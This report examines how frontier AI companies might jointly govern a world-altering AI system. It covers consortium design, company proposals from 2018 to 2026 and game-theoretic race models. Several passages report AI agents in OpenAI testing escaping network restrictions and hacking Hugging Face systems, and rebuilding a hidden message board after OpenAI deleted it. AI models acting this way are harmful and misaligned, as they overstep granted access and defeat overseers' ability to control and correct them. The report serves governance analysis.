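# Frontier AI companies as joint holders of authority over a world-altering AI system

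## What joint authority by AI companies would mean

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI systems. Under joint authority, they would decide together how to develop, release and use those systems, through a common body whose decisions bind each company. Several proposals for such bodies appeared in 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and models from Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers. Nearly all of the proposals concern testing and standards. It is a much larger question whether such a body should also make decisions about a system powerful enough to determine who governs.

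In a hypothetical case, five companies have formed a joint body. One of them finds in testing that its newest system can break into and disable every rival AI program on earth, including those run by outside companies and foreign governments. Its engineers believe a competitor abroad will have a similar system within weeks. The five companies have a few days to decide whether to use the system, lock it away, destroy it or hand it to a government.

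Joint authority leaves open whether the company that built the system decides alone or all five decide together, whether they must all agree or three votes suffice, and who could stop them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the real companies of 2026, different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. The paper also describes a partial precedent for the system's capability. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while no human directed the individual steps. This was the same kind of act as disabling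 every AI program in the world, but on a far smaller scale.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. That level rises as models improve, so someone has to keep updating the cutoff. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes that a standards body choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), set thresholds on them and update both regularly. Any organization with a model above the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". Under this method, a company could lose that status if it didn't improve its models as the thresholds rose, and whoever picked the benchmarks would have considerable influence over which companies qualified.

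A world-altering system is an AI system whose use could decisively and perhaps irreversibly change who holds power or how humanity lives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes of "almost unimaginable power". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with some 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. A narrower system could also meet the definition, such as the one in the invented case, which need only be very good at breaking into computers, if that leaves its owner without rivals. Irreversibility matters more than generality because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Perhaps no single system will ever meet the definition, and power will instead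 shift through many releases, none of which looks decisive at the time. In that case, a body that waited for a single decisive decision would act too late.

A consortium is a standing body through which several frontier developers make decisions that bind its members. Most existing arrangements fall short of that. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. The signatories set some deadlines in December, and according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each is to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026. Each company is still making its own promises, since none of the signatories can overrule another. The standards body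 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might grow into a consortium, but its enforcement powers were still undecided when Stan (2026) described the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

A mandate is a recognized right to decide for others, conferred by a procedure that those affected can accept. A company does not gain one by being skilled or serious. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic's "constitution", the document in which the company sets out what its Claude models should value. The paper argues that publishing one's reasoning provides transparency but not legitimacy, and that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". People disagree about how demanding the procedure must be. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a paper about rule by a superintelligent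 machine, uses a strict test from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse.

### Five levels of authority

People who argue about company control of AI often have different amounts of control in mind. The scale below, devised for this report, sorts joint bodies by what they are allowed to decide.

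1. Shared information and standards. Members tell one another about dangers and agree on how to test for them, and each then does as it sees fit. An example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded to work on safety and industry standards, as 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, notes in a Chinese news report on the newer plan.

2. Inspection of members. The body, or someone acting for it, may look inside a member's operations. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece, recommends the peer scrutiny of the nuclear industry as a model; American operators founded their own safety institute in December 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The nearest equivalent for AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and training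 processes. Embedded evaluators are the first of the three steps that Amodei proposed in September 2026 and that The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lays out.

3. Limits on the pace of development. The body may tell members to slow down or pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and the discovery of one triggers a pause across the group. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to grow more slowly so that the prevention of risks has time to keep up. His second step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to unchecked progress.

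4. Decisions on release and access. The body may settle whether a finished model reaches customers, and which customers. Under Hassabis's plan developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release; later a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Only the later stage amounts to authority over release, because a developer can decline a voluntary review and ship anyway.

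5. Decisions on the use of a world-altering system. This is the invented case, and none of the plans above goes so far. A distant relation is the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which ten AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, promised to shut down their systems when things go awry, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. There, though, each company undertakes to switch off its own machines. It gains no say over anyone else's.

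*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists comparable functions for international bodies, including building consensus on risks, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The list does not include deciding whether to use a decisive system.

A body can hold one level of authority without holding the levels below it. For example, a release board could work without any limit on the pace of research. But levels 3 to 5 depend heavily on inspection, because a company that slows down needs a way to know that its competitors have slowed down too. Amodei expects even voluntary standard-setting to go better once evaluators are inside the companies.

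### Formal and de facto authority

Authority is formal when a charter or a law grants it. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has formal authority over American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the industry funds FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. AI companies could also write their own charter, which would bind only those who signed it.

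AI companies can hold de facto authority without anyone granting it to them. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and enough computers can run the model. Training a frontier model and running it at scale both require compute, the supply of specialised chips housed mostly in large data centers. The companies hold the weights, most of them control large amounts of compute, and they employ the people who know how to use both. They therefore decide how the models are used unless somebody stops them. In the passage that Axios quotes, Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centers, train the models and have the greatest expertise in using them.

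Each company holds this power individually, and a consortium would start with none of it. Suppose that in the hypothetical case four members vote no and the fifth, which owns the system, goes ahead anyway. The four can protest, sue or call the government, but by then the system may have already done what they voted against. To make the vote enforceable, the members would have to give the consortium some control over the system, such as shared custody of the weights or an off switch that an outsider can operate.

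Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, meaning that someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to order this. A state needs both as much as a consortium does. The recommendations that California's governor unveiled on November 18, 2026 cover both. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law.

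Possessing an AI system also doesn't give a company perfect control over it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI deleted the board its agents had been using to leave one another messages and rebuilt the service involved. After testing resumed, the agents set up another board within days.

### Choices in the design of a consortium

The first question is who may join. Hassabis would admit any organization whose models reach the thresholds, and his framework could apply to models from any country. Amodei's second step covers only companies in democracies. The rule for the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is undecided, and 李 reports a worry within the industry that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, whose weights anyone may download. In the invented case, the membership rule largely determines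 the decision in advance, because the rivals whose programs would be shut down have no vote.

The companies would also need a voting rule. If any member may act alone, the most eager of the five decides for everyone. A majority rule requires three votes. Under unanimity, the most reluctant member decides, and one mistaken or self-interested refusal can block a step that the other four rightly consider urgent. Which rule produces fewer bad decisions depends on how many members there are and how well each one judges, and formal models can quantify this. The rule for stopping can also differ from the rule for starting. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the rocket launch, where every station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A charter should also state what happens if time runs out before the members agree. If they have only days to decide, whether the owner can then proceed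 or must wait may matter more than whether the threshold was three votes or five.

Enforcement could mean publicity, fines, expulsion or the loss of a shared resource. It could also rely on state power, as in Hassabis's proposal to make passing an assessment a condition of entering the American market. David Robinson, who until recently helped lead safety work at OpenAI, doubts that companies can do without that power. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law". Rosenbacke and colleagues add that formal enforcement powers need to be tested, calling a right to stop that nobody has ever used or tried out "a claim, not a fact".

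An appeal lets a member that lost a vote, or an outsider whom the decision could harm, take the matter to someone else. If an agency supervised the consortium, it would be an obvious body to hear appeals. In ordinary disputes over standards, the appeal can come after the decision takes effect. If the act is irreversible, an appeal is useless unless it suspends the act, and suspension uses up some of the few days the members have.

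A member company that may leave at will can take its weights, staff and data centers with it, so the other members' decisions are only advice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. If members can leave freely, the group cannot require them to hold a model back and must rely on their willingness. A notice period longer than any likely emergency would help, as would a rule that certain duties continue after a member leaves, but companies may refuse to join on such terms.

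### Other possible holders, and the arguments

AI companies are one of several candidates to hold this authority. It could also be held by a single government, a few great powers acting together, all states through an international agency, or bodies of citizens. Amodei told CBS, in an exchange quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company, and that some joint oversight by democratically elected governments might be the direction to take. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. It also summarizes a proposal for countries outside the two leading powers, such as India, Japan and Brazil, to open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements. Citizens have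 so far had at most an advisory role. Anthropic and a nonprofit convened about 1,000 Americans to revise Claude's constitution, but Obsolete complains that the use of such advice remains entirely up to the companies. A flaw in the companies' claim to authority therefore counts against them only to the extent that another holder would handle the same decision better.

There are two main arguments for the companies. They build the systems, so they understand better than anyone what the systems can do and how they might fail. They can also act quickly, which matters because, as Amodei observes, laws take time to pass and AI is advancing very fast.

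There are four arguments against giving AI companies this authority. First, they have no democratic mandate; "No one voted for this", as Obsolete puts it. Second, they have money at stake. Sharma and Monalisa ask, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, why a pause should depend on the judgment of firms that stand to gain from moving first. Third, competition law restricts agreements among rivals, and Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Fourth, a host government may be able to dictate the decision or take it over. Each company has at least one host government, meaning a state whose law and force apply where the company has its headquarters, staff or data centers.

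## What the companies have proposed, from 2018 to 2026

Since 2018, AI companies have published plans for governing their most powerful systems. OpenAI wrote the earliest plan when its leaders were unsure how far off such systems were, and the plan left most of the details for later. The 2026 plans include boards, deadlines and waiting periods. In most, the companies help write the rules, and a government or an independent board can enforce them.

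### OpenAI's early promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

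Few companies offer to stop competing with a rival and help it, but OpenAI kept the important judgments for itself. It would decide whether the rival had the right values, was careful enough and had a better than even chance of success. The offer also assumes a single front-runner. If three projects were equally close to AGI, each could conclude that the other two should stop.

The promise fits awkwardly on the five-level scale. A company that stops competing is limiting its own pace, which resembles level 3. But it would also be lending its engineers to the front-runner, which might then finish sooner, with one fewer independent project to check it. The Charter doesn't specify who would govern the remaining project. In a separate clause, OpenAI committed to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power.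 This clause covers how OpenAI would use such influence, not whether it ought to have it.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited its promise to assist a rival, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as a sign that its structure gave it good incentives. By April 2026 it had dropped the promise from its principles (Euronews, 2026). It could do so without another company's agreement because it had made the promise alone.

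A later plan involved other companies. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, offered two ways for the leading developers to coordinate on systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Alternatively, the developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organization backing the agreement. This is authority at level 3 and an early version of what Amodei now calls pacing.

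The post doesn't specify a rate or a way to measure one. If the developers agreed that the best model could gain at most 10 points a year on a common test, a company whose new model gained 15 would have to shelve it, weaken it or wait. Developers learn exactly what a model can do only after training it, so the limit would have to apply either to what they do with finished models or to the size of their experiments. They would also have to replace the test often, because it couldn't measure further growth once every model got full marks.

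The three men modeled their inspection proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A similar authority for AI would cover every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a system, so it would hold authority at levels 2 and 4. Companies could first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement them, but the final authority would be international. The post also calls for "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems, though the three men admitted that they did not yet know how to design the mechanism.

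They rejected the idea of simply stopping because they thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. The objection also applies, less severely, to their own cap on growth, because a developer outside the agreement could keep going at full speed unless somebody was watching it.

The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies actually founded in 2023, was much more modest. It works at level 1, so each member still decides what to do with its own models.

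### The brokerage model

In 2026 the companies took up a model from American finance, the self-regulatory organization, in which an industry-run body makes and enforces rules for its members under the oversight of a federal agency. A Lawfare contributor traces the idea's spread to his own April proposal for an AI counterpart to FINRA, which regulates brokers. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, and Google adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO".

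An industry-funded body is appealing partly because it could hire testers and revise its methods without waiting for a new statute each time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in only four years, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

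Hassabis published the fullest version on July 14. He believes AGI is "probably only a few short years away" and wanted the body running within months. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes voluntary reviews, up to 30 days before release, in which testers would probe models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", the government could require models to pass it.

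Making voluntary testing compulsory would shift a great deal of power. The benchmarks and pass marks that the staff had chosen as technical guidance would gain legal force, including against companies that had no part in choosing them. Someone would also have to decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and a developer with a model nearly ready for release would have a stake in that decision.

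To address the conflict of interest, Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority, filled with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and other experts. The majority protects against open industry control if its members really are independent. That may be difficult to arrange, because most leading researchers in the field have at some point worked for a large AI company. Among the Turing laureates best known for modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton spent years at Google and Yann LeCun at Meta. The appointment rules and the sources of members' income would matter at least as much as the number of independent seats.

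If the board worked as Hassabis intends, the companies would supply money, models and expertise but wouldn't have enough votes to control its decisions. Axios also reports that the board could coordinate a slowdown, which would extend its authority to level 3 as well as level 4. So the most powerful body any of the companies' leaders proposed that summer would not have been a consortium run by its members.

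*AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) found that Hassabis and the heads of the other two leading developers, Amodei and Altman, all favored outside testing before release and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. All three wanted the United States to set the terms. A week after Hassabis's essay, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that support was building. By then, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator on the same model. Lawfare, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

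Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would start at the end of 2026 at the earliest, according to the Chinese news report by 李. The plan belongs at level 1 for now, because the founders have not yet decided whether the authority could enforce anything.

The dispute over membership is partly technical. A developer that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model or patch its safeguards after release, but a developer of open models can't, because anyone may already have a copy. A standard that required every member to be able to recall a dangerous model would therefore exclude open developers without naming them. There might be a good safety reason for such a standard, but it would also reduce competition for the founders. If the government later made the authority's standards a condition of selling in the United States,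 three companies would have drafted the entry rules for the rest of the market.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went further than the summer's plans for testing. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, which he attributes mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

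Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (to make them reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and build safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study dangerous behavior directly. He believes one or two more years of that work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

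The first of Amodei's three steps is the embedded evaluator. A team from an outside organization such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished model. He takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others.

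In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on progress. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to make some of this possible. In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

The three steps give power to different groups. Embedded evaluators can look and report (level 2), but they can't order a company to do anything. Agreements with authoritarian states are a matter for governments. Developers would jointly limit one another's work only under the agreement among companies in democracies (level 3). That is the most authority any of the 2026 plans would give the companies as a group, and even there Amodei expects to need government help.

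Altman soon agreed that the frontier needed pacing, The Indian Express reports, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has given evaluators quite the access that "employee-like" suggests. Even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has trade secrets that full access could expose. If evaluators' access is limited, an agreement to slow down that depended on them would have weaker verification than the September essay implies.

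### From agreement to legislation

In the second part, published on November 30, Amodei summarizes the middle step of his plan differently. He had proposed in September that the companies coordinate, with government support where the law was an obstacle, but now writes that "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI". Most of the new essay outlines legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

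According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, the principles would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developers can lose control of it. Government agencies or government-licensed private testers would examine models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret.

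The speed limit would put a delay between finishing a powerful model and using it to develop an even more powerful successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports a possible delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this could grow over time.

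If a company needs 60 days to build a successor with its newest model's help, a 90-day wait before that help begins would stretch the cycle to 150 days, and a 14-day wait would stretch it to 74. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the engineers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A delay gives people time to find problems but doesn't by itself make a model safer, and somebody still needs the authority to extend the delay if a problem is found.

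In September, Amodei had considered two methods of pacing. One would limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, and the other would block any model that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers thresholds, with a qualified agency in charge, because a company could then move faster by making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless developers equally. But the limit would be easier to check, because counting chips is easier than judging whether a safeguard is good enough.

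Parekh describes the testing power and the thresholds as close to a license to train, controlled by the government, and considers this the most far-reaching idea in the essay. According to thezvi, Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every rule. A certificate from a standards body would therefore not protect its members in court.

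Critics have attacked the plan as too weak. thezvi thinks a company could fairly easily evade the spirit of the risk reports if it wanted to, and that testing and audits need consequences the essay doesn't yet spell out. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams. Amodei is also asking for laws, but he and Casar disagree about whether there is a safe way to build such systems. Amodei believes there is, says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, and thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build them first.

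Altman and Brockman published their own essay, "People must remain in control of the future", within hours. Parekh reports that they call for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as safeguards prove effective. In 2023 they had suggested limiting how much capability grows each year. A limit relative to people could instead hold a model at a given level for as long as the safeguards were lacking. But Parekh finds no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement in the new essay, whereas the 2023 post proposed an international inspector. The two companies now seem to want the same kind of limit but to disagree, at least publicly, about who should impose it.

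### What the companies have signed

The commitments that companies have signed are weaker than those in their essays. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting on September 29 without signing, although Microsoft had helped to found the Frontier Model Forum.

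The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems
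- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports of both

The companies will also meet to establish standards and best practices. They state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of joint authority. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The six companies could each hire a different auditor, measuring different things, and would then learn little about whether their rivals were being careful.

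The accord therefore reaches level 1 through the meetings but not level 2, because no common body inspects anyone. Trump called it "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduces the terms to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In a clause that could matter more later, the signatories agree that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations as the technology develops. Standards that they write in voluntary meetings would be the natural starting point.

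The shutdown promise in November's Paris call covers more drastic action than anything in the accord, but each company would judge its own system. Such a promise is hardest to keep when the system is valuable and the evidence of danger is ambiguous, which is also when a second opinion with some authority would help most.

### Why none of the plans reaches level 5

No company claims level 5, the joint right to decide how a world-altering system is used, in the documents discussed here. The table shows each plan's highest level and who would decide.

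| Plan | Highest level | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Closest to 3 | OpenAI, about its own work |
| OpenAI, superintelligence post (2023) | 4 | An international authority; developers or governments for the growth limit |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | 1 | Each member |
| Hassabis, standards body (July 2026) | 4 | A board with an independent majority, under federal supervision |
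| Amodei, three steps (September 2026) | 3 | Companies in democracies, with government support |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | 1 | Each company |
| Paris call (November 2026) | Off the scale | Each company, about its own systems |
| Amodei, five principles (November 2026) | 4 | Government agencies |
| Altman and Brockman's essay (November 2026) | 3 | Not specified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | 1 so far | Undecided |

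Altman has gone further and argued against anyone having that kind of power. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compares AGI to Tolkien's ring of power, which "makes people do crazy things". He proposes sharing the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. If developers spread capability evenly, or kept it below an agreed limit, the question of who should control a decisive system might never come up. But neither approach covers what a company should do if it finds it has built one anyway.

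The plans also leave a gap at that point because most of them apply authority when a model is released. In the invented case of the five companies, the owner could disable every rival program just by running its system in its own data center, without selling access to anyone. A rule that a model must pass a test before it enters the American market would not cover this. Amodei's second essay comes closest to covering it, because its proposal would let the government act against a model still in training.

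A standards body could still move up to level 5 without anyone deciding that it should. Its tests would first go from voluntary to compulsory, which Hassabis openly intends. They would then extend from released models to internal ones, also for a sound reason, since the incidents of 2026 happened before release. By then the body would be ruling on systems that the public had never seen and possibly didn't know about.

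The body would also have to decide whether the company should delete the models that fail, lock them away or keep studying them, since their weights would still be on the company's computers. The company might ask to use a failed model defensively, for example to find and repair weaknesses in power grids before a foreign competitor's system can exploit them. This request is plausible, since Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or use maliciously. Approving the request would be a decision about use, and if the model was powerful enough, it would be a decision at level 5.

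An emergency could bring this about faster. The body's staff would have the test results, know the engineers and understand the system, while a legislature would be hearing of it for the first time. The companies and the government might both turn to the body for a decision because it was ready to make one. A charter could guard against this by stating that the body may block or delay a use of the system but never authorize one, and by naming the public authority that takes over when a system passes some threshold. That authority would need people who understood the system well enough to act within days, or the decision would fall to whoever held the weights.

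## What formal models predict about a small group of developers

Whoever holds the weights of a dangerous system will usually decide with rivals in mind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rivalry pushes even careful companies to take risks and when a pact among them would hold. Nobody has measured what a company would gain by winning the race, or how often it would misjudge a system, so every payoff and probability in these models is illustrative. The models are more informative about whether the danger rises or falls with more developers, better information or a stricter voting rule.

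### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

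Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance that its own victory ends in disaster. That matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

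s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

When μ and the enmity between teams, e, are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by making its own victory dangerous. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

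If all five developers merged, the one remaining team would have no competitor and would choose full safety. If they stayed separate but shared the winner's profits, enmity would fall. But if a sixth developer stayed outside the merger, there would again be two teams and, at full enmity, a 50% risk. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. If five teams promised a safety level of 0.9, each would still gain by secretly choosing a lower one, so enforcing the promise would take inspection and penalties, which means authority at levels 2 and 3.

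Sharing information, the most modest thing a consortium can do, makes this race more dangerous. With two teams and the same parameter values as before, the risk is 50% when neither team knows anything about capabilities and 67% when both know everything about them. The risk rises because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. On this model, a standards body that only published its members' test scores side by side could do harm.

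Adding teams doesn't always change the risk in the same direction either. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than haste, the weak teams take chances. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

These results depend on the race having a finish line and a single winner, and on each team making one choice about safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that AI companies might instead run a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that in many industries later entrants have done better than pioneers. If coming first is worth little, developers have little reason to cut corners on safety. The model also assumes that a merged team can make its system completely safe by choosing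 to, which no developer can promise today.

### What would make cooperation pay

Askell and her co-authors, who were all at OpenAI at the time, treat safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them took care but each has a reason not to. Suppose two companies earn 6 each if both take care and 3 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the careful one earns nothing. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does (10 rather than 6, or 3 rather than 0), so both race and earn 3 each.

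Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other will cooperate, a bigger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. With the payoffs above, trust alone can't solve the problem, because racing has the higher payoff even against a company that is certain to take care. Trust would start to help if a consortium could fine a cheater enough to cut its payoff from 10 to 5. Taking care would then be the better choice for any company at least 75% sure that the other would do the same.

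A newer model lets the cost of losing control exceed the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions that has not gone through peer review, consider two states that can each either pause or race toward superintelligence. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how far one side is ahead, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be. They find four regimes:

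- In Safe Harmony, both sides pause because nothing they could win is worth the danger.
- In Preemption, both race, even if both expect it to end badly.
- In Trust, each would pause if it were sure of the other, and each races if it is not.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

According to the formulas in the preprint's appendix, if two sides are level, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is low, then both race when the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust regime, and above 8.9 both pause without any agreement. If the loser instead keeps 30% of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

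A consortium helps most in the Trust regime, where its members already want to pause and lack only the assurance that others will. In the Preemption regime, assurances are useless because each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped. Companies might also be in a different regime from their governments. A company that comes second loses sales and perhaps its independence, while a state may fear subjugation. But a company also has less to lose in a catastrophe than a country does.

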